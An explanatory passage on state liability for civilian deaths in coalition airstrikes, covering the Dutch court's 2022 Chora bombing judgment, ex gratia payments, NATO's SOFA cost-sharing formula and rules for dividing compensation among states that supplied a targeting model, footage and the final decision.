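Claimants won a case over a 2007 bombing in Afghanistan. On 16 June 2007, the Taliban attacked the Chora valley, and that evening Dutch commanders in the NATO-led force decided to stay and defend it. Overnight, F-16s dropped 28 guided bombs. Between 3.10 and 3.43 a.m., they struck a walled family compound, known as quala 4131, three times. Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims of 2007 Afghanistan Attack* puts the death toll at 18, from four families. Airwars' *The Bombing of Quala 4131* (2024) counts at least 11 dead.

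Survivors and relatives sued the Dutch state, and the district court in The Hague ruled for them on 23 November 2022. *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)* (Bamnios) provides a translation of the judgment. The latest relevant information about the compound was a report, about 15 hours old, that Dutch troops had come under fire from roughly that direction. Dutch staff had also marked enemy units in the area about 20 hours before the bombing. Neither report showed that anyone had fired from the compound itself, and the Taliban had been advancing past it. The court found no sign that anyone had checked whether the compound was a fighting position. A controller had "positively identified" the target before the bombs fell, but this meant only that the pilot was looking at the building already on the list.

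The government conceded that it would have needed newer information. It argued that there must have been intelligence about Taliban leaders in the compound, but that not everything had been written down. The court found this too vague, because a state that deliberately bombs a residential compound has to be able to explain why it took the compound for a military target. According to Airwars, the ministry said that vital evidence must have been lost or destroyed, while the victims' lawyers argued that it had probably never existed.

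The court therefore assumed that a reasonable commander would not have had enough information to treat the compound as a military target, and ordered the state to pay. It did not find that the compound was civilian or that anyone had committed a war crime. The Dutch government, the UN mission in Afghanistan, the Afghan human rights commission and NATO's leadership had all previously concluded that the Dutch force complied with the law.

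The families did not have to work out NATO's share of the responsibility. The Netherlands accepted that the bombing was its own act, and the judges noted that it had kept full command of its troops and held a red card, the right to refuse a mission. A country in C's position could expect the same treatment.

Just Security reports that some Dutch soldiers complained that the judges had used hindsight, and that the lawyer Marten Zwanenburg thought the ruling imposed a heavy burden of record-keeping. That burden was heavy for troops defending a valley at night, but it is much lighter for a planned strike with a decision support system, which can save the evidence automatically. If A keeps the model's records and refuses to release them, however, C could lose in court because it cannot explain A's label. C's agreement with A should therefore guarantee access to the records, or require A to cover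 any compensation C has to pay because it lacks them.

In February 2023 the defence minister announced that the state would not appeal, mainly because it had no further information to offer. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2023) adds that the state would pay compensation once it had established the amount. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Chora bombing vs State of The Netherlands* still lists the amount as undecided. The ministry had previously said that the claimants had received money for lost property and livestock, according to Courthouse News Service's *Dutch court finds 2007 bombing of Afghan village unlawful*. That money did not settle their claims for the dead.

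### Paying without a court order

An ex gratia payment can reach families within weeks, because nobody has to prove that a state broke the law. It may also be the only money available if A, B and C all took reasonable care. PAX argues that a fair response to civilian harm should not depend only on whether the strike was lawful. In its research in Hawija, PAX found that survivors mainly wanted a public apology and individual compensation, and it believes the government's refusal to discuss these demands drove them to court.

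The weakness of these payments is that the government decides who gets them and how much. The Netherlands has refused to pay individuals in Hawija but offered compensation to the Mosul families. After Kunduz, Germany paid the same $5,000 for a death as for an injury. A coalition could publish a scale of payments before its first strike, with higher amounts for deaths and for families who have lost their main earner. It should not require families to give up their right to sue in exchange for payment. If a family later wins in court, the judges can deduct what it has received.

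### What the paying state can recover

Suppose C pays the families the full €1,000,000. Article 47 leaves open whether C can recover part of it from A and B. Nollkaemper and colleagues would give C that right, but C would have to justify the amount based on factors such as how much each state contributed, how foreseeable the harm was and who was at fault. A treaty on damage from space objects has a simpler rule for collisions that harm a third state. The two launching states divide the cost according to fault, or equally if each state's share of the fault can't be established.

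States have shared the cost of compensation before. Nauru sued Australia alone over phosphate mining on the island, which Australia had administered together with Britain and New Zealand. Australia settled without formally accepting legal responsibility, and Britain and New Zealand later contributed to the settlement.

This right of recovery would not help C if A and B had broken no obligation, because they would then share no responsibility. If C wants them to contribute anyway, it needs their agreement before the strike.

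### NATO's cost formula

NATO countries already have such an agreement for accidents involving troops stationed in one another's territory. Under Article VIII of the 1951 NATO Status of Forces Agreement, if a visiting army's lorry hits a civilian's car, the host country handles the claim under its own law and pays the driver. It then sends the visiting states a proposed division of the cost, which counts as accepted if they do not reply within two months.

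If one visiting state alone is responsible, it pays 75 per cent and the host pays 25 per cent. If several states are responsible, they pay equal shares, and a host that is not responsible still pays half as much as each visiting state. For example, if two visiting states are responsible for a claim of €1,000,000 and the host is not, each visiting state pays €400,000 and the host pays €200,000.

| Responsible for the damage | Each visiting state pays | The host pays |
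|---|---|---|
| One visiting state | €750,000 | €250,000 |
| Two visiting states | €400,000 | €200,000 |
| Three visiting states | about €285,700 | about €142,900 |
| Two visiting states and the host | about €333,300 | about €333,300 |

The formula is quick to apply because nobody has to measure fault. It works the same way even if nobody can tell whose forces caused the damage. Because the host pays a share, it also has a reason not to set compensation too high at other countries' expense.

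This procedure would not apply to the warehouse, because the agreement excludes war damage from it in hostilities to which the North Atlantic Treaty applies, and generally covers only members' home territory. A coalition could still use the procedure as a template, with three changes. The coalition should remove the host's share, since otherwise the country whose people died would help pay the compensation. It would need its own claims office to do the host's work. It would also have to state that lending a model or supplying footage can make a country responsible, because Article VIII was written for the acts of visiting troops and their civilian staff.

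### Four rules for A, B and C

Suppose the three states have promised the families €1,000,000, whatever a court might decide. Four possible rules lead to different bills in the three versions of the warehouse strike:

| Rule | A hid the model's fault | The footage was three weeks old | C ignored a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | A third each | A third each | A third each |
| Control over the final decision | C pays | C pays | C pays |
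| Cheapest prevention | A pays | C pays, or A if its display dropped the date | C pays |
| Common fund | The fund pays, then probably charges A | The fund pays, then charges whoever the inquiry names | The fund pays, then charges C |

**Equal shares** allow quick settlement because they require hardly any evidence beyond a list of who contributed. But with three contributors, each state bears only a third of the cost of its own mistakes. Suppose C could avoid €300,000 in expected compensation by spending €150,000 on better checks. The coalition would save €150,000 overall, but C's own share of the compensation would fall by only €100,000, so it might not pay for the checks. C could also reduce its share from a third to a tenth by bringing the number of contributors to ten. A small country that supplied one drone for a day would pay as much as the country that flew every mission, so it might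 decide not to take part.

If **control over the final decision** determines the shares, C saves the whole €300,000 and has good reason to pay for the checks. The evidence is also fairly simple, namely the approval log and proof that C was free to refuse. But A loses no money by hiding a fault, and a powerful country could have a smaller ally's officer sign the approvals. If the partners counted a veto as control, some might give up their red cards to save money, which would remove a check that protects civilians.

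Charging the state that could **most cheaply have prevented the error** encourages the precautions that prevent the most errors for the money. Suppose the coalition attacks 200 buildings, four of which are really shelters. A could prevent two of the mistakes by testing its model on crowded shelters for €100,000, or €50,000 per mistake. C could prevent three by sending a drone back to every building at €5,000 a flight, which would cost €1,000,000, or about €333,000 per mistake. A should then pay, although C would still have its legal duty to verify each target.

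This rule needs the most evidence, because the three states would have to reveal what their precautions cost and how well they work. Each would be tempted to exaggerate its own costs, and after a disaster almost any missed precaution looks cheap. The states could avoid much of this argument by assigning the precautions beforehand to the officer each country names to answer for its part of the system. An inquiry would then only have to find out who had skipped an assigned precaution. If two states had failed, they could split the compensation.

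A **common fund** encourages governments to report mistakes early, since a government can admit that a strike killed civilians without immediately having to pay all the compensation. To pay the families, the fund needs evidence only of who died and that a coalition strike killed them. It can settle the states' shares later under any of the other three rules. Suppose each state deposits €1,000,000 and the fund pays the warehouse families. Until the inquiry ends, each state has in effect paid a third. If A expects to be charged for everything, it has a reason to delay the inquiry, because B and C together remain about €667,000 out of pocket until it ends.

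The fund's rules should therefore set a deadline, perhaps a year, after which any state still withholding evidence pays the bill. B could still keep a source secret if it thought that was worth the money.
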